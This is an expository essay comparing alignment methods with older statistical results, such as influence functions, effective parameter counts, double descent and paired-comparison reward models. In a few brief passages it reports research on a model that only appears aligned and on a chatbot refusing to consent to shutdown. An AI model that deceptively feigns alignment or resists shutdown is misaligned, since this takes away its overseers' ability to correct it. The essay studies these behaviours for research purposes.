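# How alignment research rediscovered results from classical statistics and econometrics

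## What counts as a rediscovery

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people want them to. Several of its methods match results that statisticians, econometricians (who apply statistics to economic behaviour) and psychometricians (who measure mental abilities from test answers) worked out decades earlier. Such a match is usually called a "rediscovery", which implies that the later researchers didn't know the older work and should have. That criticism is sometimes fair, but in other cases they knew the older work and cited it, and the interesting question is which parts they used.

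Inverse reinforcement learning is a good candidate for a rediscovery. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000 as a way to infer the reward an agent pursues from its observed behaviour. Economists already had a method of inferring preferences from the sequences of choices people make when they plan ahead. It is called dynamic discrete choice, and John Rust had published on it in 1987. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) write that the two methods had "independent origins" and find that their mathematics has since become very similar, down to the formula for the probability of each choice. With both methods, many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. This matters to engineers who plan to train an AI system on an inferred reward, and they could have learned something about it from the economists.

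### What each field wants from data

*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias et al., 2025) defines alignment broadly enough to cover most of the work that goes by that name. Under its definition, alignment is any process that changes a model's parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts, while taking account of a distance ‖f(θ) − g(ω)‖, where ω is a target and f and g translate the model and the target into comparable terms. The target may be observed human behaviour, as when developers train a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers, or a set of written principles. Some of this work happens before release, while safety evaluations and interpretability (the study of the inner workings of a trained network) mostly come later. More than 1,500 papers with alignment-related keywords appeared in 2024.

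Much of alignment research is statistics, even when it isn't described that way. Ratings come from a sample of raters, and an evaluation is a measurement. Rodemann and colleagues complain that researchers who align models to observed behaviour often ignore the assumptions they rely on, such as a representative sample and a well-defined population. They add that the resulting biases, unlike ordinary sampling error, don't shrink as the dataset grows.

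The older disciplines use data for different purposes. Psychometricians use right and wrong answers to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. Econometricians often want to predict the effects of a policy that nobody has tried. Denmark, for instance, has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that historical data offer almost no guide to the effect of a lower tax. Rawat and Rust describe how a team of economists instead estimated Danish consumers' preferences from the way they owned and traded cars, then simulated other tax rates. In the simulations, combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher fuel tax made most citizens better off, raised more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

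Machine learning researchers more often want a system that works. Rawat and Rust also describe a Google Maps project that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters. The aim was to recommend better routes, so the individual parameters did not need to mean anything. Route quality improved by 16–24%.

The standard account of this split is Leo Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001), whose subtitle, "The Two Cultures", has become a name for it. Breiman pictured nature as a black box that takes in variables x and puts out responses y. Members of the data modelling culture assume that a particular random process, such as a linear regression, operates inside the box, then estimate its parameters and test how well it fits the data. Members of the algorithmic culture treat the inside as unknown, look for any function that predicts y from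 x, and judge it by its accuracy on data not used to fit it. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the data modelling culture.

Two of the paper's cases show what Breiman meant. In the first, the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to determine whether a compound contained chlorine from its mass spectrum, a record of the weights of its fragments. Breiman had spectra for 30,000 compounds and set 5,000 aside for testing. Standard statistical methods worked badly on spectra of varying length, so he built a decision tree out of 1,500 yes-no questions, and it was right 95% of the time. When a friend in the Berkeley statistics department heard about the tree method, the friend's first question was "What's the model for the data?" In the second case, a well-known university statistician studied faculty salaries by running a regression on gender and 25 other variables. The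 gender coefficient was significant at the 5% level, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination. Breiman objected that the analysis had focused on the model and neglected the problem, including whether it was even possible to answer the question with the data.

According to Breiman, machine learning developed largely outside statistics, among young computer scientists. Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, agrees that they mostly ignored traditional statistics and adds that they often succeeded. One would expect rediscovery under these conditions, but they are not evidence that a particular author hadn't read a particular paper.

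Breiman's division also leaves out the distinction between models that describe data and models of the process that generates them. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for work on the mathematics of causation, recalls in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* (2020) that he first thought Breiman's paper was drawing this distinction. He was unhappy with its emphasis on prediction. His complaint matters here because econometrics is largely about this distinction. A function can predict very well without showing what would happen if somebody intervened.

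### Five terms and one example

Suppose a school wants to know whether private tutoring raises its pupils' exam marks. The average number of marks that tutoring adds is the *estimand*, the quantity the school wants to estimate. An *estimator* is a procedure for estimating it. The obvious one is the average mark of the tutored pupils minus the average mark of the others.

This can go badly wrong. Say that half the pupils are struggling and would score 50 without a tutor, that the other half would score 70, and that a tutor adds 5 marks for anyone. Say also that 80% of the struggling pupils have tutors, against 20% of the rest. Then the averages are:

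- tutored pupils: 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 75 = 59
- untutored pupils: 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 70 = 66

The estimator gives −7 when the true effect is +5 because struggling is a *confounder*. It affects both who gets a tutor and what mark they get, so the association between tutoring and marks differs from the effect of tutoring. Data from more pupils would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

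That is a failure of *identification*. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, found more than two dozen terms for identification in econometrics that share one underlying idea. Let φ be everything that unlimited data of the available kind could reveal, and θ the quantity of interest. Then θ is identified if, given the model, φ determines it uniquely. In the school example, φ consists of two averages, 59 and 66. These averages fit both a world in which tutoring adds 5 marks and struggling pupils seek it out, and one in which tutoring lowers marks by 7 and a lottery decides who gets it, so they don't determine the effect of tutoring.

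Now let the school hand out tutors by tossing a coin. Writing X = 1 for a pupil with a tutor, X = 0 for one without, and Y for the mark, the estimand becomes

θ = E(Y | X = 1) − E(Y | X = 0),

the difference between the two average marks. Both groups are now half struggling, so the averages come to 65 and 60, and the difference is the correct 5. The estimator is the same subtraction as before. What changed is how the data came about. Lewbel stresses that identification logically comes before estimation, since no estimator can home in on a quantity that the data leave open, and that it always requires a model, even in an experiment. Here the model includes the assumption that the coin really decided who got a tutor.

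The school could also skip the coin and compare struggling pupils only with each other, 55 against 50, if struggling was the only confounder and the school knew which pupils were struggling. But ability in mathematics is a *latent variable*, which means nobody observes it directly. Teachers infer it from answers to questions, and the difficulty of the questions is latent too.

The problem with inferred rewards has the same form as the school's. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that distinct reward functions can produce the same choice probabilities. When they do, no number of recorded choices can distinguish them, so selecting one requires something other than data.

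### Multiples, and a formula from medicine

Historians of science have long recorded cases of people finding the same thing twice, which the sociologist Robert Merton called "multiples". In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) cites a list of some 150 that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had compiled by 1922, and observes that scholars had kept rediscovering the idea of multiples itself for centuries. He favours the explanation that once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated, and enough people are attending to a problem, someone will solve it. He even argued that all discoveries are in principle multiples, so that the ones made only once need special explanation. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on Merton's work, mentions Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other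 people made them again.

Cavendish's successors could hardly have known about his results, but the older results behind alignment methods were published in journals. Merton's definition also covers published work. In a rediscovery, he wrote, the signals from the original discovery "are lost in the noise" of science as an information system, and somebody has to send them again. He therefore denied that repetition is simply waste, since a published idea may go unnoticed and a second discovery makes others more likely to take it up. Repetition also gives some confirmation that the idea is correct, although people have independently arrived at the same errors too. Merton added that few scientists stay calm on learning that their hard-won result is "only" a rediscovery, which is one reason to be careful about calling it one.

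A paper in a diabetes journal provides a small, clean example. Tai (1994), in *A mathematical model for the determination of total area under glucose tolerance*, set out to compute the area under a curve of blood glucose over time. The method cuts the area into narrow strips and treats each strip as a rectangle with a triangle on top. If the curve has height yᵢ at time xᵢ and rises to yᵢ₊₁ at time xᵢ₊₁, the area of the strip is

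yᵢ(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ) + ½(yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ) = ½(yᵢ + yᵢ₊₁)(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ).

The right-hand side is the trapezoidal rule, which calculus students learn early on. The abstract calls the method "Tai's Model", which suggests, but does not prove, that Tai did not know the formula was already in textbooks.

The name illustrates a law that the statistician Stephen Stigler proposed in 1980: no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer. Stigler credited the law to Merton so that it would apply to itself. The law is partly a joke, but it is also a useful warning against relying on a method's name to decide who discovered it first.

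### Four relations and a test

Tai's formula appears to be an *independent rediscovery*, meaning that its author reached an established result without knowing or using the earlier work. Three other relations to earlier work can look similar at first.

*Renaming* changes only the vocabulary. Economists call a certain formula for choice probabilities the multinomial logit, and machine learning researchers call the same formula softmax, so a search for one name may miss work that uses the other. The same word can also refer to different ideas. In economics, a "policy" is something a government does, such as a tax, while in reinforcement learning it is a rule for choosing actions.

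In *open borrowing*, the later researchers cite the older work and use it, often without all of its theory. METR, a research non-profit, measures an AI system by its "time horizon", which is how long people take to complete tasks that the system solves with 50% probability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) says that the method draws on item response theory, the models psychometricians use to estimate abilities and question difficulties together. It also says that METR used the time a task takes people as a proxy for its difficulty, instead of estimating difficulty as a parameter as psychometricians do.

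*Extension* means knowingly using older work and adding to it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put latent task difficulty back into the analysis of METR's data and let it vary along a flexible curve with the time a task takes humans. The curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so longer tasks in that range are hardly any harder for an AI. This counts as an extension because the result is about AI systems and was not in any psychometrics textbook.

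Four questions help to tell these relations apart:

1. After matching the symbols, is it the same mathematical object?
2. Which version came first?
3. Did the later authors cite the earlier work?
4. What did each side lack that the other had?

A line of algebra shows that Tai's formula is the trapezoidal rule, which is centuries older. The formula came without a bound on its error, which anyone who knew the rule by its usual name could have looked up in the numerical analysis literature. For a smooth curve, the error shrinks with the square of the gap between readings.

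Inverse reinforcement learning is a harder case. Economists attribute the apparent randomness in people's choices to a part of their utility that the observer cannot see, while computer scientists assume that the agent itself randomises. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) nevertheless calls dynamic discrete choice and the maximum-entropy version of inverse reinforcement learning "fundamentally equivalent", because they lead to the same inferred rewards. According to the paper, the two fields differ mainly in their goals. Economists want the exact reward so that they can simulate new policies, and identifying it requires a strong assumption about one of the available actions. Computer scientists accept a set of rewards that fit the data. So the answer to the first question can be yes even when the two fields interpret the same equation differently.

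The question about citations needs the most care. A citation shows that the authors knew of a work, but they may also have known of work they didn't cite. Some results become so familiar that people stop citing anyone for them, which Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". People who use derivatives, for example, don't cite Newton. Several of the best-known supposed rediscoveries clearly don't pass this test. Influence functions, which approximate how a fitted model would change if one observation counted slightly more, came into deep learning under the name statisticians had given them. So did causal mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that doesn't. Stigler's law makes names poor evidence of who was first, but when a new field keeps an old field's technical term, somebody had almost certainly read the old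 field's papers.

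## Effective degrees of freedom and influence functions in neural networks

Neural networks often have more parameters than training examples. Classical statistics suggests that such models should fit the noise in their data and predict badly, yet many predict well. One way to explain this is to count the parameters a network effectively uses, which may be far fewer than it has. Alignment researchers also want to know which training examples led to a given behaviour, such as a chatbot's objection to a shutdown. Statisticians had tools for both questions by about 1980, and in linear regression both tools use the same set of numbers.

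### Leverage and degrees of freedom

Suppose five pupils have had 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 hours of tutoring, and their school fits a straight line to predict marks from hours. A pupil's *leverage* is how much the line's prediction for that pupil rises when the pupil's own mark rises by one. The leverages are 0.38, 0.28, 0.22, 0.20 and 0.92. If the pupil with 10 hours had scored 10 marks more, the line's prediction at 10 hours would have been 9.2 marks higher, because no other pupil had a similar number of hours.

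The five leverages add up to exactly 2, the number of parameters in a straight line (a slope and an intercept). Least squares, the usual fitting method, computes its fitted values by multiplying the list of observed outcomes by the matrix P = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, where each row of X holds one observation's inputs. The leverages are the diagonal entries of P, and they sum to p, the number of parameters, as long as no input is redundant. Statisticians call this sum the *degrees of freedom* of the fit.

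Many models have no such matrix, and others have parameters that they barely use. The statistician Bradley Efron gave a definition in the 1980s that covers them all. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, write the effective degrees of freedom of a fitted model f̂ as

df = (1/σ²) Σᵢ Cov(yᵢ, f̂(xᵢ)),

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the outcomes. Each covariance measures how closely a fitted value follows its own outcome when the noise changes, so it generalises leverage. For least squares the formula gives p.

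The count determines how far a model's training error understates its real error. For new outcomes at the same inputs, the expected squared error exceeds the expected training error by 2σ²·df/n, where n is the number of observations. For the five pupils, that is 0.8σ². This result, known as Efron's optimism theorem, holds however the model was fitted.

Ridge regression is the standard example of a model that has more parameters than it uses. It minimises the squared error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, which pulls the coefficients towards zero. Let d₁, …, dₚ be the eigenvalues of XᵀX, which measure how much the inputs vary along p perpendicular directions. Along each direction, ridge regression keeps a fraction d/(d + λ) of the least-squares fit, so

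df = Σⱼ dⱼ/(dⱼ + λ).

If a model with four parameters has eigenvalues of 100, 10, 1 and 0.1, and λ = 1, the fractions eigenvalue / (eigenvalue + λ) are 0.990, 0.909, 0.500 and 0.091. They add up to about 2.49, which is the model's effective number of parameters. With λ = 10, that number would be only 1.51.

### From splines to neural networks

*Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (Maddox, Benton and Wilson, 2020) traces this sum back to William Cleveland, who introduced it to work on splines (smooth curves built from polynomial pieces) in 1979. Stephen Gull applied it to image reconstruction in 1989. In 1992, David MacKay used it to work out how many directions in a neural network's parameter space the data had determined, and John Moody argued that it could serve as a proxy for a network's error on new data.

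A network has no matrix XᵀX, so MacKay took the eigenvalues from the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. In linear regression the Hessian is XᵀX (up to a constant), so the linear regression formula is a special case. A direction in parameter space counts as one parameter if its eigenvalue is far above λ, because the data then determine the parameters' values along it, and as almost none if its eigenvalue is far below λ.

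Maddox and colleagues credited the formula to MacKay and applied it to modern networks. They trained versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, at different widths and estimated each network's effective parameter count from 100 eigenvalues of its Hessian. Among the networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly, the wider ones had more parameters but a lower effective count, and they did better on new images. The researchers also trained a classifier with 2,181 parameters. Moving its parameters along the 500 flattest directions left the label of every point unchanged, but a move about 100 times smaller along the three most sharply curved directions changed its decisions substantially.

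In many networks, doubling the weights in one layer and halving them in the next changes the Hessian's eigenvalues but not the function the network computes. Maddox and colleagues acknowledged this known weakness and compared only networks whose parameters were set up the same way.

### Double descent

The ResNet18 experiment was an attempt to explain *double descent*. As a model gains parameters, its error on new data usually falls, then rises as the model starts to fit noise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to a second fall, which begins once the model is large enough to fit its training data exactly.

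Evan Hubinger's *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”*, a 2019 post on the Alignment Forum, credits Belkin's group with discovering double descent and treats it as strong evidence that training favours simple solutions. Hubinger found this both interesting and worrying, because a bias towards simplicity might favour a model that pursues its own goal and only appears to be aligned.

F. Vallet and colleagues demonstrated double descent in 1989, thirty years before Belkin's group, in an experiment with artificial data (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020, *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*). They varied the amount of data instead of the number of parameters, but the effect depends on the ratio of the two. Manfred Opper and colleagues published a theoretical result in 1990, and in 2000 Robert Duin plotted curves for real data that look much like Belkin's. Much of this work appeared in physics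 journals and at pattern recognition conferences. Loog and colleagues also say that Belkin's group went significantly further by showing the effect in random forests (averages of many decision trees) and in two-layer neural networks.

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that for several kinds of model, double descent doesn't contradict the older account, in which error first falls and then rises with complexity. The easiest case is Belkin's curve for decision trees, which plots error against the total number of parameters. Belkin and colleagues first increased that number by letting a single tree grow more leaves. A tree can't have more leaves than there are training examples, so after that point they added more trees and averaged them. The second fall in error begins exactly where they switched. When Curth and colleagues varied the number of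 leaves and the number of trees separately, neither produced a double descent, and by switching earlier they could move the peak or remove it. A commenter under Hubinger's post had already made the same objection about the trees.

Linear regression is harder to explain, because there seems to be only one way to add parameters. When there are more features than the n observations, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly, and Belkin's group chose the set with the smallest total size. Curth and colleagues prove that this choice amounts to condensing all the features into n new ones and fitting a coefficient to each. Adding features beyond n therefore improves these new features without increasing the number of fitted coefficients.

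Curth and colleagues then replaced the raw parameter count with an effective one. Trees, boosting (which adds trees one after another to correct earlier errors) and linear regression all predict by taking a weighted sum of the training outcomes, f̂(x) = Σᵢ sᵢ(x)yᵢ. The effective count is n, the number of training observations, times the average of Σᵢ sᵢ(x)² over a set of inputs. If a model predicts by averaging the 10 nearest of 10,000 observations, each of those 10 has a weight of 1/10, the squared weights add up to 1/10, and the effective count is 1,000. When they plotted error on new data against this count, the curves for all three methods returned to a U shape. They did not test deep networks.

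Curth and colleagues computed the count of effective parameters on new inputs. This matters because when a model always fits its training data perfectly, changing an outcome changes its fitted value by the same amount. Every leverage is then 1, so Efron's count is n however well the model predicts. Classical statisticians mostly studied errors at the original inputs. Curth and colleagues show that a second descent can't occur there among models that fit perfectly, which may be part of the reason earlier statisticians hadn't run into it. Patil and colleagues have since extended Efron's definition to new inputs. Their measure is the number of features an ordinary least-squares model would need to have the same gap between training error and error on new data as the model being measured. In a simulation with 100 observations and up to 300 features, this number fell once there were more features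 than observations, and the best predictor had a fairly low count.

Maddox and colleagues report that the Hessian-based count also mirrors double descent in linear regression, whereas Curth and colleagues say it can't explain that case because it doesn't fall once there are more parameters than observations. The algebra supports Curth and colleagues. Adding a feature while leaving the existing ones unchanged can raise the nonzero eigenvalues d of XᵀX but can't lower them, so the sum of d/(d + λ) can't fall when λ is fixed. The agreement with ResNet18 is interesting, but the formula doesn't explain double descent in general.

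### The learning coefficient

The Hessian describes the curvature of the loss at a minimum, which approximates the nearby loss well if it is shaped like a bowl. In a neural network it usually isn't, because many changes to the parameters leave the function the network computes unchanged. Statisticians call such models *singular*. Sumio Watanabe has been developing a theory of them, singular learning theory, since about 2001.

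Its central quantity is the *learning coefficient*, κ. Near a minimum of the loss, the volume V(ε) of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^κ as ε shrinks. For a quadratic bowl in p dimensions, κ is p/2, so 2κ can be read as an effective number of parameters. A low κ means that many nearby settings are almost as good as the best one. Such a minimum takes little information to specify, and halving the tolerance ε adds only κ bits to the description.

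An example with a single parameter w shows why this differs from the Hessian-based count. If the loss is w², the settings within ε of the minimum are those with |w| < ε^(1/2), so κ = 1/2 and 2κ = 1, the count for an ordinary parameter. If the loss is w⁴, they are the settings with |w| < ε^(1/4), so κ = 1/4 and 2κ = 1/2. The second derivative of w⁴ is 12w², which is zero at the minimum. The Hessian-based count is therefore zero, as if the data did not constrain w at all, although w = 0 clearly fits them best.

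Watanabe's coefficient describes a whole class of models. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, defined a version for a single trained network with parameters w*, along with an estimator:

κ̂ = nβ[E L(w) − L(w*)], with β = 1/log n.

Here L is the training loss, and E is an average over random parameter settings near w*, with low-loss settings more likely. In practice, one changes the parameters slightly many times and records how much the loss rises. For the loss w⁴, the estimator gives exactly 1/4 without the extra term that keeps the settings close to w*.

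Lau and colleagues tested their estimator on deep linear networks, whose true values are known, and found it accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. They also applied it to ResNet18, whose true value is unknown. Larger training steps, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower estimates and better accuracy on new images. One advantage of the coefficient over the Hessian is that it stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of parameters, including the doubling and halving of layers.

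Bayesian statisticians may find the estimator familiar. In 2002 David Spiegelhalter and colleagues proposed the deviance information criterion, which compares models by their fit and their effective number of parameters. In the same notation, their count is

p_D = 2n[E L(w) − L(w̄)],

where E is an average over the posterior distribution (the settings that remain plausible given the data) and w̄ is the posterior mean. Both formulas take the average loss of plausible settings and subtract the loss at a central one. The factor of 2 is there because p_D counts whole parameters and κ counts halves. Applied to the loss w⁴ with a flat prior, p_D comes to 1/2, exactly 2κ, so the 2002 formula already handled the example on which the Hessian fails.

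Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n, where the older criterion in effect uses 1, because Watanabe had proved in 2013 that this value recovers the leading terms of a standard Bayesian measure of model quality. They also measure from the trained parameters rather than the posterior mean. The posterior mean would be a poor choice for a network, since the average of two good parameter settings can be a bad one. They give Watanabe full credit but do not cite Spiegelhalter, MacKay, Moody or Maddox.

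Alignment researchers care about the learning coefficient, κ, because of a trade-off that Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) describe in *You Are What You Eat*. Suppose a network could learn either an accurate, aligned solution or a simpler, misaligned one that is slightly less accurate. In Bayesian learning from n examples, each solution has a score of roughly n times its loss plus κ log n, and the one with the lower score is more probable. If the misaligned solution's loss is 0.01 higher and its κ is 10 lower, it remains more probable until there are about 9,100 examples, even though the aligned solution fits the data better. The theorem is about Bayesian learning, and it is an open question how well it describes the way developers train networks.

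### Influence functions

An *influence function* extends the idea of leverage from an observation's own fitted value to the whole model.

The derivation is short. Let J(θ) be the average loss over n training examples, let θ* be the parameters that minimise it, and let L(z, θ) be the loss on a single example z. Reduce the weight of z by a small amount ε. The new optimum θ(ε) minimises J(θ) − εL(z, θ), so the gradient (the vector of first derivatives) is zero there:

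∇J(θ(ε)) − ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives H·(dθ/dε) − ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, where H is the Hessian of J. Hence dθ/dε = H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*). Removing z altogether corresponds to ε = 1/n, and by the chain rule the loss on a test example z′ changes by approximately

(1/n) ∇L(z′, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

This is a gradient times an inverse Hessian times another gradient, and it estimates the effect of removing an example without retraining the model.

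In linear regression, the exact change in the coefficients from removing an observation is the formula's estimate divided by one minus that observation's leverage. The true change is 1.25 times the estimate for the pupil with 4 hours of tutoring, but 12.5 times for the pupil with 10 hours. The average leverage is p/n, so the approximation is good when observations far outnumber parameters, but neural networks often have far more parameters than observations.

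*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) credits the influence function formula to the statisticians Frank Hampel (1974) and Dennis Cook (1979). Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it into machine learning in 2017. Their main practical problem was the size of the Hessian H, which has one entry for every pair of parameters, so they approximated the product H⁻¹∇L without inverting H.

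In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues used a much faster approximation to apply influence functions to a model with 52 billion parameters. Nobody had previously applied them to a network with more than 300 million. The researchers wanted to know whether a worrying output is pieced together from memorised text or comes from something more general. In one test, a chatbot declines to consent to a shutdown and says that it enjoys living and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential training passages shared short strings of words with the chatbot's answer but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage was from a novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and the next was about a man close to death in a desert.

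Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread over many training passages, which suggests that the models' typical behaviour doesn't come from memorising a few of them. Influence dropped to almost nothing when a passage's key phrases appeared in the opposite order, a surprising limit on the models' generalisation. They searched only part of the training text and analysed the models as they were before the extra training that turns them into assistants.

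### What the formula estimates in a network

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it, but neither is true of most neural networks. Samyadeep Basu and colleagues compared the formula's estimates with the results of retraining networks after removing a training example, and called the estimates "fragile" and "erroneous".

Bae and colleagues broke the discrepancy down into five parts:

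- Retraining from a fresh random start can end at a different minimum.
- To make the Hessian invertible, researchers add a constant λ to its eigenvalues, a step called *damping*, which keeps the parameters close to their old values.
- Developers usually stop training early, so retraining also changes a network simply by training it for longer.
- The formula replaces a curve with a straight line.
- The computer solves the resulting equations only approximately.

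The random start, the damping and the early stopping accounted for most of the gap. For most networks, the errors from the straight line and the approximate solution were at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues concluded that in neural networks the formula is a fairly accurate estimator of a different estimand, which they named the *proximal Bregman response function*. It describes how the parameters would change if the network had to do worse on one example while its other predictions and its parameters stayed close to where they were.

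Damping also connects influence functions with the effective parameter count. It replaces division by d with division by d + λ, which multiplies each direction's contribution by d/(d + λ). Each direction adds this same fraction to the effective parameter count in the ridge formula.

The new estimand is probably the one safety researchers need for some purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. But someone asking why a chatbot resists shutdown wants to know what would have happened with different training data, and the answer may involve large changes in how the network works. Grosse and colleagues expect their method to miss such changes. They tested their estimates against the proximal response and left open how well that response captures what happens in training. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions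 performed poorly in most of their tests. One fundamental reason they give is that a change in a model's parameters doesn't necessarily go with a change in its behaviour.

Researchers have still largely adopted the new target. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that the original form works poorly in practice and presents the proximal response as a remedy. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), which studies the influence of groups of examples, judges estimates against the proximal response instead of retraining. This makes the estimates easier to check, but their agreement with the proximal response is not evidence about what retraining would do.

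### Influence without a Hessian

A newer method avoids the Hessian. It samples many parameter settings from around the trained network, as the learning coefficient's estimator does, and records for each one the loss L(z) on a training example z and a measure φ of the behaviour of interest. If the two tend to rise and fall together, giving z more weight will lower the average of φ. The average changes with the weight on z at a rate of −β Cov(φ, L(z)). When the settings follow a Gaussian distribution around a single minimum, this reduces to the classical formula, but the covariance is still defined when the Hessian has no inverse.

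This quantity is called the *Bayesian influence function*. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) attributes it, for neural networks, to Kreer and colleagues (2025), and notes that the statistician Paul Gustafson described the same derivative in 1996 as "local case sensitivity". The paper's own term is *susceptibility*, which comes from physics, where it measures how a material responds to an outside force such as a magnetic field. A susceptibility differs from the Bayesian influence function only in that the extra weight on z is taken from all the other examples.

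Wang and colleagues used susceptibilities to correct a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers. It learns from human preferences between pairs of answers through the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. Reward models tend to favour long and heavily formatted answers. To measure this, the researchers used a benchmark in which the model picks the better of two answers. The longer or more formatted answer is the better one in the Easy part and the worse one in the Hard part. Their 9-billion-parameter reward model scored 87.6% on the Easy part and 42.4% on the Hard part, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

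Researchers computed the susceptibility of the benchmark losses to each of 74,508 training pairs. They then solved for the smallest set of changes to the pairs' weights that should make the model worse on the Easy part and better on the Hard part. After retraining with the new weights, accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on the Hard part and fell by 14.0 points on the Easy part. Overall accuracy barely changed, but the gap between the two parts shrank from about 45 points to 17. On a second benchmark, the model lost 1.4 points. The best published result from a rival method, which suppresses formatting features inside the network, was a gain of 13.2 points on the Hard part, although for a different model.

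The intervention also reduced accuracy by 44.1 points on the Easy version of the benchmark's harmless requests, which may look dangerous but which a chatbot should answer. Wang and colleagues used the weights to find out why. They identified 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a full answer to a short refusal. The method had reduced the weight of these pairs, apparently in large part because the preferred answer was longer. When the researchers restored the pairs' normal weight and retrained, the drop shrank to 13.3 points and the improvement on the Hard part remained.

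The same weights also improved smaller and larger models from the same family, by 16.0 and 13.6 points on the Hard part, but improved a model from another family by only 2.8 points. Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end AI chips. A more basic problem is that the researchers used one benchmark both to define the bias and to measure the improvement, and consulted the second benchmark when choosing their settings. The weight changes were also far too large for the theory, which covers only small ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the theory as a guide to the direction of the change.

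### Which of these were rediscoveries?

Double descent comes closest to a rediscovery. Belkin's group presented it as something earlier researchers had overlooked, but it had been in the literature since 1989. Missing the older papers did some harm, though not much, because they had already shown that regularisation (penalties like the one in ridge regression) helps near the peak in test error, and that some methods have no peak at all. The later work added evidence that the effect is widespread and brought it far more attention.

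Maddox and colleagues borrowed the effective parameter count openly, citing its history back to 1979. In linear regression, Efron's theorem shows that the count gives the exact gap between training error and error on new outcomes. The theorem doesn't cover the Hessian-based version used for deep networks, which is a proxy whose value has to be shown by experiment. The extensions to new inputs are a clear gain for statistics as much as for machine learning.

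Lau and colleagues knowingly extended Watanabe's theory. Their estimator closely resembles the deviance information criterion, but it has its own derivation and a different purpose, so it isn't a rediscovery. The missing citation to the criterion may still have practical consequences. For instance, both the estimator and p_D, the criterion's effective number of parameters, can be negative, and statisticians have two decades of experience interpreting negative values of p_D. In return, the local coefficient gives statisticians a parameter count that works for a single network of realistic size and doesn't depend on how its parameters are written.

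Researchers also borrowed influence functions openly from classical statistics, but without carrying over the assumptions behind them. The classical formula approximates the effect of removing an observation under certain conditions. After researchers began applying it to neural networks, it took five years for anyone to work out in detail what it estimates when those conditions fail. The borrowing did extend the method from regressions with a handful of coefficients to language models with billions of parameters.

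Alignment researchers also borrowed susceptibilities, crediting Gustafson and physics, and then extended them. Statisticians have mostly used influence to find observations that distort a result. Wang and colleagues reversed the calculation to choose training data that would produce a desired result.

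## Reward models and the statistics of choice

Reward models like the one Wang and colleagues corrected come from *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots. Developers ask people to choose the better of two answers, train a reward model on those choices, and then tune the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Statisticians and psychologists have worked on the second step, inferring scores from paired comparisons, since the 1920s.

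### From comparisons to scores

If two answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, a reward model assumes that a person prefers the first with probability

P(1 beats 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can identify only the differences between rewards. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of −log P(winner beats loser).

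Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this formula for paired comparisons in 1952. Ernst Zermelo had already used it in 1929 to rank chess players, and the psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a similar one in 1927. Duncan Luce extended the formula to more than two options in 1959. In 1974 the economist Daniel McFadden made each option's score depend on its features, such as the cost and duration of a journey, and named the result conditional logit.

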